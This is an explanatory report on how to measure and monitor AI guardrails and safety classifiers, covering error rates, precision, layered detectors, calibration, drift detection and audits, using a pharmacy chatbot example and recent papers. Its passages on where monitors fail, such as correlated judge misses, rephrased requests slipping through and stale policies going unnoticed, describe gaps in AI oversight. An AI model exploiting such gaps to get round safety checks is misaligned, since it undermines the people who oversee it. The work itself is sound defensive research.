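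The detector can also change unnoticed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how well fixed rules and LLM judges stop dangerous actions by agents. For one of the judges, the service ran a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field stored with each call.

### What the surrounding system changes

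A detector's position in the system decides which inputs it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one design, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. The researchers set the larger classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. If it would also flag 0.1% of live traffic, and the small classifier passes on all of those exchanges, the larger classifier flags 1% of what it receives. Its flag rate is ten times as high, even though the detector, policy and threshold are the same, because the small classifier has removed the 90% of traffic that was easiest to judge.

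Detectors in layers also make some of the same mistakes, so their separate error rates don't determine how often all of them miss. If two detectors each miss 10.5% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 1.1%. Yang tested two LLM judges with that miss rate on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block, and both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%. Adding the second judge halved the misses, whereas an independent one would have cut them to about a tenth.

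A set of 174 fixed text patterns combined much better with a judge. Alone, the patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. Together with one of the judges, they missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independent errors would give. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

where P_joint is the share of violations that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, and the patterns with one judge to about 2.1.

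The patterns probably do better here than they would elsewhere, because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of Yang's three collections of actions. On the third, they missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked, and their errors overlapped more with the judges' errors. It is also unclear why the judges' errors overlap with each other. Some actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

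Testing a detector alone also may not show how much it adds to other layers. Yang extended the patterns with a set for cloud services, which lowered the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no further actions that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, yet for each group of judges it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

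Those last figures count an action as a miss if the detector sends it to a human reviewer. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a reviewer, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether those actions counted as catches or misses. The right way to count them depends on whether the system around the detector has a reviewer available to decide.

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for layered guardrails, warns that layers fail together if they share training data, base models or policy categories. According to its formal analysis, if a shared fault makes the layers miss more often than the system can tolerate, improving them one at a time won't fix this. Using different kinds of detector may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all three were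 trained on the same kind of data.

Finally, users react to blocks, which changes the inputs. Suppose 10,000 customers each ask the pharmacy one permitted question, the detector flags 1% of them, and every blocked customer rephrases once. The new wording is often similar, so the detector blocks 40% of the second attempts. That means 100 customers are refused and try again, and 40 of them are refused a second time. The detector has blocked 140 of 10,100 permitted messages, or 1.4%, but only 0.4% of customers end up without an answer. A test on messages recorded before the pharmacy switched the guardrail on would give neither figure. People with violating requests can rephrase too, so the miss rate per message understates the chance that a persistent customer gets through. None of the evaluations described here measured these reactions.

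### What a separate measurement can claim

Let Q₁ be the distribution of violating inputs at some position in the system, and Q₀ the distribution of permitted ones, both under policy version p. The two rates are then

TPR = P(s(x; d, p) ≥ T) for x drawn from Q₁

FPR = P(s(x; d, p) ≥ T) for x drawn from Q₀

With a fixed detector, policy version and threshold, the rest of the system can affect these rates only by changing the distributions Q₁ and Q₀. An earlier filter changes them when it removes easy cases, and customers change them when they rephrase blocked questions. The detector therefore has the same rates in any two positions with the same Q₁ and Q₀, even if the systems around it differ.

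A team can measure a detector's quality apart from the architecture, but only for a stated input distribution and policy version. "The detector misses 10% of violations" is incomplete because it leaves out both, whereas another team could check the claim that "under version 2, the detector misses 10% of violating questions typed on the website." Even the complete claim doesn't give the system's failure rate, which also depends on which violations the other layers miss.

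### A procedure

1. Name the policy version, and decide whether a verdict applies to a message, a conversation or an action.
2. Draw inputs from the position where the detector will run, in the form in which it will receive them.
3. Have at least two people label each input by that policy version, without seeing the detector's verdict.
4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, and set T on one group of permitted inputs.
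5. On other inputs, report the true-positive and false-positive rates at that T, with 95% intervals.
6. Report the rates separately for each language, channel, length and subject that matters.
7. Test the whole system separately, counting the violating requests that ended in forbidden content and the permitted requests that went unanswered.

Steps 4 and 5 need different inputs because a threshold always fits the data used to set it. If the pharmacy sets T at the 30th-highest score among 3,000 permitted questions, the detector flags exactly 1% of those questions, barring ties. The pharmacy needs new questions to find out whether the detector also flags 1% of other traffic. It has to repeat both steps after a change of model, because the old threshold can fail even if the detector still ranks inputs well. To test for a channel that doesn't exist yet, the pharmacy can hold out an existing one,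 as in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

Violating inputs are the hardest part of the sample to collect. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are violations, and the detector flags 900 of them along with 9,990 permitted messages. Reviewers check 5,000 random messages from the 989,110 it didn't flag and find no violations. At 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 590 missed violations, so the true-positive rate could be as low as 60%. Reviewers can narrow this range by labelling more messages that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. The pharmacy could also write 200 violating questions, but it would then have to report the true-positive rate as measured on those questions, not on customers' questions.

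### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on how common violations are. If v is the share of violating inputs,

precision = TPR × v / (TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v))

The table applies this to a million inputs and a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Violating share of inputs | Violations flagged | Permitted inputs flagged | Precision |
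|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, it raises about 11 false flags for every correct one because permitted inputs outnumber violations by 999 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct there, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.09% while still catching 90% of violations.

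Whether a precision of 8.3% is acceptable depends on what happens when a message is flagged. If the customer gets a reply that points to a pharmacist, 1% of customers with permitted questions are slightly inconvenienced. If a human reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from a million messages a day takes about 545 hours daily.

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for agents that follow an outsider's instructions or otherwise behave abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

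One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with 12 false alerts for each true one. By the formula above, the same error rates give a precision of about 80% when half the sessions are attacks. Precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions resemble attacks. Changing only that share moved precision at a 2% attack rate between 3.9% and 11.7%. A detector's precision is therefore hard to interpret without the share of violations and a description of the permitted inputs.

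### How many examples are enough

A test with no false flags doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags among n independent permitted inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

If the detector flags none of 3,000 permitted prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its false-positive rate, with 95% confidence. At a million permitted prompts a day, that bound still allows up to about 1,000 false flags daily. If the detector flags three of the 3,000, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%.

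The rule assumes the prompts are a random, independent sample of the traffic. The pharmacy learns much less from 3,000 variations on 50 questions than from 3,000 separate questions. The limit for a subgroup depends on its size. If 60 of the prompts came from Lisbon and the detector flagged none of them, the rate for Lisbon could still be almost 5%.

True-positive rates need confidence intervals as well. If the detector catches 180 of 200 violating questions, its measured rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 94%. Another detector that caught 184 of a different 200 would not be clearly better.

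Some published figures at strict false-positive rates rest on very small samples. Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors of prompt injection on familiar and unfamiliar sources, and report the share of attacks that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. But each of their familiar test sets has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%. On these sets, a 1% limit therefore allows no false alarms, and by the exact form of the rule above, the true false-positive rate at that threshold could be as high as 7%.

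### Labels carry the policy

Error rates measure how often a detector's verdicts differ from the labels, and those labels depend on the policy, as an experiment at Uber shows. Pal and colleagues' benchmark of 2,180 messages includes 180 that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one. For example, a pharmacy customer might ask, "Where is my order, and can I take two tablets tonight?" Uber's guardrail blocked 166 of these mixed messages (92.2%).

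| How the researchers labelled mixed messages | Accuracy (%) | Permitted messages blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Should pass | 88.6 | 17.1 |
| Should be blocked | 95.6 | 3.6 |

The guardrail gave identical verdicts in both rows. It made 166 errors on mixed messages if they should pass, and 14 if they should not. The difference of 152 errors is 7% of the benchmark and accounts for the whole gap in accuracy. Improving the classifier cannot settle which figure is right, because the organisation has to decide how to treat customers who send such messages.

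That decision can depend on the system. If the pharmacy's assistant can answer the question about the order and refuse the one about the tablets, the input check should let the message pass. If the assistant tends to answer both and no output check follows, the input check should block the message. The policy version should state this choice. Otherwise, two teams can label the same messages differently and both believe they followed the rules.

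Labels are also uncertain where people disagree about how a rule applies. In Yang's study, a second person relabelled 224 agent actions without seeing the original labels and agreed on 193 of them, or 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Yang's kappa was 0.817, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 24% of the actions. The researchers discarded the 31 disputed actions, which made the remaining labels more reliable but probably made the test easier, because people tend to disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a third person settles the disputed labels, and a detector is right on 95% of the agreed actions and half of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 95% without the disputed actions and 89% with them. It is better to report results for the two groups separately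 than to choose between those figures. A long list of disputed cases also suggests that the policy needs clearer wording.

At very low false-positive rates, even rare labelling errors matter. Suppose 0.1% of the inputs labelled "permitted" are really violations, and the detector catches 90% of those. The labelling errors alone produce a measured false-positive rate of 0.09%. Before a team reports a rate of 0.1%, it should recheck every apparent false flag. It should also recheck a sample of the other labels, because correcting only the apparent errors always makes the detector look better.

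### What a score means

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often inputs are violations, so that, for example, 70% of inputs that score 0.7 are violations. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier research which found that modern neural networks are usually overconfident, meaning that fewer than 70% of those inputs would be violations. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability.

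A single detector doesn't need calibrated scores if its threshold is set using labelled data, although Akinrele and Gowda argue that a guardrail with a strict limit on false alarms needs them for its threshold to work as intended. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores without changing how they rank the inputs, so for any threshold that flags 1% of permitted inputs before scaling, there is a threshold afterwards that flags exactly the same inputs.

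A team needs calibrated scores when it sets a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is. If the pharmacy considers a missed violation 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, it should flag any message with at least a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being a violation. To apply that rule, it needs scores that are accurate probabilities on its own traffic.

A score calibrated on a balanced test set doesn't meet this need. When label shift changes the share of violations from v to v′, the odds of a violation change as follows:

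new odds = old odds × [v′/(1 − v′)] / [v/(1 − v)]

On a test set with equal numbers of violating and permitted messages, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the message is a violation. If only 0.1% of live messages are violations, the same score means a chance of about 0.23%. To flag every live message with at least a 4.8% chance of being a violation, the pharmacy would have to set its threshold at 0.98 on the test set's scale.

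The scale of the scores also matters when a system combines detectors. The final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* multiplies a probe's raw score by 0.55 and a classifier's by 0.45, then adds the results. If a model update doubled the spread of the probe's scores, the probe would have twice as much influence on the verdict, even with the same multipliers.

### Comparing unlike detectors

If one detector catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of permitted inputs, while another catches 80% and flags 0.5%, the figures don't show which is better. Comparing them fairly requires setting both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate and then comparing the true-positive rates. A prompted LLM that answers only "allow" or "block" has one operating point, so the other detector's threshold has to be set to match its false-positive rate, as Fomin did when he compared his probe with commercial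 guardrails.

Comparing detectors by how many attacks they catch at a fixed false-positive rate can give a different ranking from comparing their overall scores. On Akinrele and Gowda's test of harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, DeBERTa and RoBERTa had almost the same macro-F1, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, RoBERTa caught 44% of the harmful requests and DeBERTa caught 34%. On their look-alike test, a detector based on simple word statistics had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 23% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

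These figures show the best each detector could do at the 1% target, because the researchers took the thresholds from the test results. A deployed detector would use a threshold set on earlier data and might miss that target. The macro-F1 scores, by contrast, show how the detectors performed with thresholds the researchers froze before testing.

Matching detectors' refusal rates on one set of inputs also doesn't match them on other kinds of input. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the same public chatbot conversations. The probe missed fewer recorded attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A company whose customers are mostly scientists would have to match the detectors on scientific requests, and might then prefer a different one.

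### Choosing what to compare with

A comparison can mislead even at matched rates if the researchers choose the competitor after seeing the test results. Researchers have measured this effect with safety routers, which read each request and send it to whichever of several language models they expect to respond safely. The obvious alternative is to send every request to the single safest model.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, point out that one major routing benchmark picks the best single model using the test results, while the router must choose without them. They measured how this affects a comparison on 393 requests, keeping whole categories of request out of training. The table shows the average share of test requests that received a harmful response.

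| Models available | Router (%) | Safest model on the test requests (%) | Safest model on the training requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 |
| 44 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

The router looks 4 to 8 percentage points worse than the model chosen with hindsight, but 1 to 3 points better than the model a company could have chosen in advance. With 44 models available, at least one gave no harmful responses in each group of test categories, but nobody could have known beforehand which one.

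Distribution shift causes most of this effect. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that the same categories appeared in training and testing, choosing a model with hindsight added only 0.3 to 3 points, and the router beat even that model. The model that did best on familiar categories was then usually close to the best on the test.

The corrected comparison doesn't show that the router is valuable. The router's median advantage over the model chosen in advance was zero, and in 82% to 91% of the groups of models tested, it sent every test request to that model. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest rate of harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, which a comparison of harm alone would not reveal.

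The same mistake is easy to make with guardrails. If the pharmacy tests five old detectors and one new one on the same questions, comparing the new detector with whichever old one scored best puts the new one at a disadvantage, because the old one was chosen with hindsight. Using those questions to pick the new detector's threshold or settings gives it an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the weights for combining pairs of detectors, although equal weights did nearly as well for their best pair. Making every such choice on one set of questions and reporting results on another avoids these biases.

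### False refusals on production traffic

Public test sets can't show how often a guardrail will refuse a particular company's customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The increase was about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

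Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

This is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because the paper doesn't report that anyone checked which flagged queries were violations. Even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 0.05% of permitted queries. The figure doesn't measure how many violations the system missed or, because shadow mode blocks nothing, how users change what they write after a refusal.

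The improvement over the earlier system is also uncertain. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a short public account of the work, reports a "much lower refusal rate", and the paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the earlier system's 0.38%. But a table in the paper gives a production refusal rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system, which makes the reduction about a third instead of almost nine-tenths. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

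Part of the discrepancy may arise because the earlier figure is per conversation and the new one is per query. A conversation with ten queries gives a classifier ten chances to refuse. The systems also guarded different models. The new system's low flag rate is good evidence that it seldom disturbs ordinary users, but the size of the improvement depends on which earlier figure is the right comparison.

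### What formal certificates add and omit

All these measurements use a finite list of inputs. Kezins and colleagues tried to prove something about infinitely many. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, each of which turns a text into a list of numbers and then computes a weighted sum. The researchers drew a box around the lists for known toxic texts and calculated the lowest sum anywhere inside it:

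z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the i-th weight, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for the i-th number, and b is a constant. If z_min is above the threshold, this proves that the classifier flags every point in the box.

Suppose a classifier gives two numbers the weights 2 and −1, with b = 0, and flags any text whose sum is above 0. Two toxic texts with the values (1, 0) and (3, 4) both have a sum of 2, so the classifier flags them. But the smallest box around them also contains the point (1, 4), where the sum is −2, so the proof fails even though there may be no text with those values.

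In the experiments, every box for all three classifiers contained such a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues can't turn these points back into text, but they argue that the failures are real because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002. Those low scores are a serious finding, but ordinary testing would have revealed them too. A single box around all the toxic texts must fail if the classifier misses any of them.

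The other method is the statistical model of toxic texts, which the start of the report describes along with its results for BERT. The table adds results for the other two classifiers and the number of permitted texts that each flagged in a separate test.

| Classifier | Threshold | Modelled region flagged (%) | Permitted texts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden's J | 55 | 6 |
| BERT | Full recall | 100 | 59 |
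| GPT-2 | Youden's J | 90 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Full recall | 98 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Both | 80 | 3 |

BERT has 100% coverage, but it also flags more than half of the permitted texts. GPT-2 has higher coverage than Llama but did much worse in the ordinary test, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with Llama's 0.99. These coverage figures were not measured at the same false-positive rate, and they also depend on the shape of the fitted distribution. The researchers had to use a simpler shape for Llama because the model's lists of numbers are so long.

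A successful certificate would give a guarantee about every point in a region, which testing a sample of points cannot do. It would still apply only to the classifier's last step, and would not show that the language model maps a new toxic text to a point inside the region. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts. The regions also cover only the kinds of harm in the original examples. A certificate for toxic comments would give the pharmacy no guarantee about questions on doses, and it would not limit how many permitted questions the classifier blocks.

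## Noticing a failing guardrail after deployment

Once a guardrail is in use, the pharmacy can see the questions that arrive, their scores, the share the guardrail blocks and any complaints. Staff may also review a few cases by hand. But nobody records the correct verdict for most messages, so the pharmacy can't count the guardrail's errors directly.

### A fault that leaves the scores unchanged

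In the pharmacy example, the same question arrives on two days, and the detector with the stale policy still applies version 1 on both.

| Date | Question | Score | Guardrail's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | How many ibuprofen tablets may I take in a day? | 0.41 | allow | allow |
| 2 March | How many ibuprofen tablets may I take in a day? | 0.41 | allow | block |

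Only the last column changes, and the monitoring software doesn't have that column. If the inputs and scores follow the same distribution as before, any alarm computed from them is exactly as likely on 2 March as on 28 February, regardless of the statistic or the amount of data it uses.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of research on changing data, calls concept shift "real drift" and a change in the inputs "virtual drift". According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), software that has no labels can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free methods assume the two often happen together. That assumption fails when lawyers revise a rule and customers keep asking the same questions.

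Complaints won't reveal this fault either, because a customer who got an answer about ibuprofen has no reason to complain. Complaints would be more useful after a policy was loosened, because the errors would then be refusals.

The pharmacy can find the fault by comparing the policy version in its logs with the current version, or by having people label recent messages under the new rules. Comparing versions takes less work, but only the labelled messages show whether the detector follows the policy it was given.

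### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Other faults often do change the scores. A common way to detect such a change is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, applied to a sliding window of recent scores:

1. Save a set of scores from a period when the guardrail worked well. This is the reference.
2. Keep the most recent scores, say the last 100, as the window.
3. For each possible score t, compute the share of reference scores at or below t and the same share for the window.
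4. Call the largest difference between the two shares D, and raise an alarm if D exceeds a limit.
5. When a new score arrives, drop the oldest one from the window and repeat from step 3.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the recent scores are 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70.

| t | Reference at or below t (%) | Window at or below t (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
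| 0.10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The largest difference is 60 points, so D is 0.6. If the next score is 0.25 and it replaces 0.55, D falls to 0.4. With only five scores, D can easily be this large by chance, so real windows are much longer.

The test is poor at finding changes that affect few messages. If a share m of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same, the share of scores at or below any value t can change by at most m, so D can't exceed m, apart from random variation. A new kind of question that makes up 5% of traffic can raise D to 0.05 at most, even if the detector gets all of them wrong.

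### An online test of four classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this method on two small fine-tuned classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a new kind. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the reference, and the window was the same length.

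Leong ran the test on 50 streams with no change, noted the highest D in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those values. The experiment had 800 runs, covering five kinds of change and 20 random orderings. The table gives the average number of new texts before the alarm for three of the changes. The last column gives the share of runs in which an unchanged stream of 500 prompts also set off the alarm.

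| Classifier | Paraphrased requests | Mixed-language requests | Public jailbreaks | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0 |

With a window of 100, the alarm came after about 40 new texts on average across all five changes. Leong counts 694 of the 800 runs (87%) as successes. The other 106 failed because the alarm went off before the change or on the unchanged stream. The false-alarm rates may be too low because the unchanged stream was also one of the 50 that Leong used to set the limit.

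The changes were far more abrupt than most real ones, because all the traffic switched at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where new texts made up a constant share of the traffic, the KS test detected the change at least 80% of the time only when that share was 20% or more.

Another method, CUSUM, adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when their total passes a limit. In the same simulation, it detected a share of 4% after about 930 messages. But it may not be reliable on varied traffic. When Leong tested it on a mixture of harmless sources, it raised false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in only 7% of streams in another. The study doesn't resolve this conflict.

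The KS test also had a higher false alarm rate on that mixture (23%) than on uniform traffic (4%). Setting a new limit using the mixture lowered the rate to 3%. The pharmacy should therefore set its limit using messages from all its channels, including any whose scores have always differed slightly.

An alarm also doesn't show that the detector has become less accurate. In one of the five conditions, Leong's software cut long texts to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless introductory material in two-thirds of them. The alarm still went off, because the scores had changed.

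### Abstaining after an alarm

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a way for a guardrail to respond to an alarm without new labels. The method turns a score into a set of possible verdicts that contains the correct one a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. This share is called coverage. If the set contains exactly one verdict, the guardrail uses it. If it contains both or neither, the guardrail abstains, and the operator has to decide some other way.

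The method starts from labelled examples. For each one, it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct verdict, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these values don't exceed. If the cut-off is 0.4, a new message with a 20% chance of being a violation has a value of 0.2 for "permitted" and 0.8 for "violating". Only "permitted" is within the cut-off, so it is the only verdict in the set. A message with a 50% chance has a value of 0.5 for both verdicts, so neither is within the cut-off and the guardrail abstains.

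The 90% figure holds only if new messages resemble the labelled examples. When an alarm suggests they don't, the method can give more weight to the examples that look most like the new traffic and recompute the cut-off. The table shows how well this worked after the change to paraphrased requests.

| Classifier | Coverage before the change (%) | After the change (%) | After reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
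| DeBERTa | 91 | 39.5 | 78.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 88 | 36.5 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89 | 17.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5 | 19 | 19.5 |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa a good deal but barely helped the other classifiers. To compute the weights, Leong trained a model to distinguish old texts from new ones using each classifier's internal states. Each state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there were only a few hundred texts, so for three of the classifiers the model separated the two groups perfectly. Every old example then received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting, and the software gave no warning.

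First compressing each state to 32 numbers solved the problem on the public jailbreaks, raising coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure coverage with this fix on the other changes.

The test was hard because all the labelled examples were permitted and all the new texts counted as violations. High coverage isn't enough by itself, because a guardrail that always returned both verdicts would have 100% coverage but abstain on every message. Leong didn't measure how often the reweighted version abstained.

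### A second model that predicts errors

Some companies have promised customers that no employee will read their messages, so they can't label live traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a second model that estimates whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is correct. This model needs only the message and the verdict, so it also works with a commercial guardrail that returns only a verdict.

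Researchers at Microsoft ran three guardrails on 13 public datasets and recorded whether each verdict matched the dataset's label. They tested the second model with the leave-one-dataset-out method. The best versions gave GPT-5.4 ten examples of right and wrong verdicts in its prompt. The table shows the best result for each guardrail.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy (%) | Second model's accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Datasets with a gain |
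|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 58 | 84 | 25.8 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68 | 79 | 11.2 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 69 | 83 | 13.6 | 9 of 13 |

The second model's accuracy is the share of the guardrail's verdicts that it correctly identified as right or wrong. A model that labeled every verdict as right would match the guardrail's accuracy, so that accuracy is the baseline for the gain.

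Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the gain generally shrinks as guardrails become more accurate. Three guardrails are weak evidence for this, and the most accurate one in the table has a larger gain than the second most accurate. When the second model was Phi-4, a smaller language model that they fine-tuned for the task, the gains fell more steadily, from 14.8 to 8.2 to 6.8 points.

Simple arithmetic also gives a reason to expect the trend. Suppose a guardrail is right on 98% of messages, and the second model marks as doubtful 62% of the guardrail's errors and 5% of its correct verdicts. That is 6.1% of all verdicts, and only a fifth of those are errors. Reversing every marked verdict would lower the system's accuracy from 98% to 94%. Most live traffic is easy and harmless, so a working guardrail's accuracy is probably much closer to 98% than to the 58% to 69% in these tests.

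The large gains may mainly show that GPT-5.4 is better at identifying malicious prompts than the guardrails it checked. A verdict is either "allow" or "block", so reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 flags as wrong would give the system GPT-5.4's accuracy. The paper doesn't report how accurately GPT-5.4 classifies the prompts directly.

The second model is more useful for deciding which verdicts to check than for estimating the guardrail's error rate. GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, and the other models' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 21 percentage points or more on average. They still tended to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could automatically accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts, with at most 10% errors among those accepted, and send the rest to a stronger detector.

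Some operators might not let even a model read the messages. Replacing each text with a noisy string of ones and zeros hides its wording, but this reduced the gains to between −0.5 and 3.1 points.

No version of this method would detect the pharmacy's stale policy, because a second model trained on February's labels would classify the guardrail's decision to allow the ibuprofen question on 2 March as correct.

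### Replaying the same test prompts

Replaying a fixed set of labelled test prompts through the guardrail helps narrow down the cause of an alarm. Since the prompts never change, a change in their scores has to come from the detector, its policy text or the model it reads. If their scores have stayed the same but live scores have moved, the traffic has changed. A prompted LLM's scores can vary between identical runs, so the pharmacy should first replay the set several times if it uses one.

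Replaying the set after every planned change isn't enough when another company runs the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of monitoring failures, cites developers' reports from March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently without an announced update. According to the paper, such changes can go unnoticed for a day to several weeks, and counting software errors won't reveal them. Replaying the set daily would limit the delay to about a day.

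The replayed set can't show how the guardrail handles questions nobody thought to include. Faulkner and colleagues make the same objection to test prompts written by researchers. Someone also has to update the set when the policy changes. Once the set matches version 2, a detector that still applies version 1 will fail on the ibuprofen questions the first time the pharmacy replays them.

### Why staff have to audit allowed messages too

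The simplest audit reviews blocked messages, because the guardrail has already collected them. The table shows three invented weeks with 100,000 messages each.

| Week | Violations sent | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 400 | 995 | 100 |
| The detector gets worse | 500 | 200 | 995 | 300 |
| Customers send fewer violations | 250 | 200 | 998 | 50 |

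In both the second and third weeks, staff who review every blocked message find 200 violations among about 1,200 messages. They can't tell whether the detector has started to miss most violations or there are fewer to catch, because the misses are all among the allowed messages. As Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless.

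A random audit of allowed messages distinguishes the two weeks, but it takes a lot of work. Violations make up 0.30% of allowed messages in the second week and 0.05% in the third, so a sample of 4,000 from each would contain about 12 violations in the second week and two in the third. Labelling extra messages that scored just below the threshold reduces the total number of labels needed, as the previous section explained.

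Staff should draw a separate random sample from each channel and language, because a new channel with few messages may otherwise barely appear in the audit.

### Using alarms to decide when to label

Sandoval and Topcu combined label-free monitoring with audits. They trained small probes to estimate, from a classifier's internal states, whether each verdict was wrong under the operator's policy. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm when the estimates show a lasting change. People or an LLM judge then label 300 examples, and the system retrains the probes. It accepts the new probes only if, on another 300 labelled examples, the true-positive rate has fallen by no more than five points and the false-positive rate has risen by no more than five points. After four failed attempts, the operator fine-tunes the classifier.

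The researchers tested their monitor on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. At the rate they added it, about 7,300 messages had passed by then, some 420 of them from the new category. A KS test on scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%. It raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the researchers' monitor raised 14.

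In a separate run, retrained probes passed the check in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. Not all of these were repairs, since the true-positive rate didn't improve in 35 of them. The median true-positive rate in the 79 cases was already 79% before retraining, close to the only pre-change rate in the paper, 81%, so many of the old probes would probably have passed too.

The audits were also easier than they would be at the pharmacy. In the one case where the paper gives figures, 20% of the test examples were unsafe, so 300 labels would include about 60 violations, compared with one or two in 300 random messages from the pharmacy's normal week.

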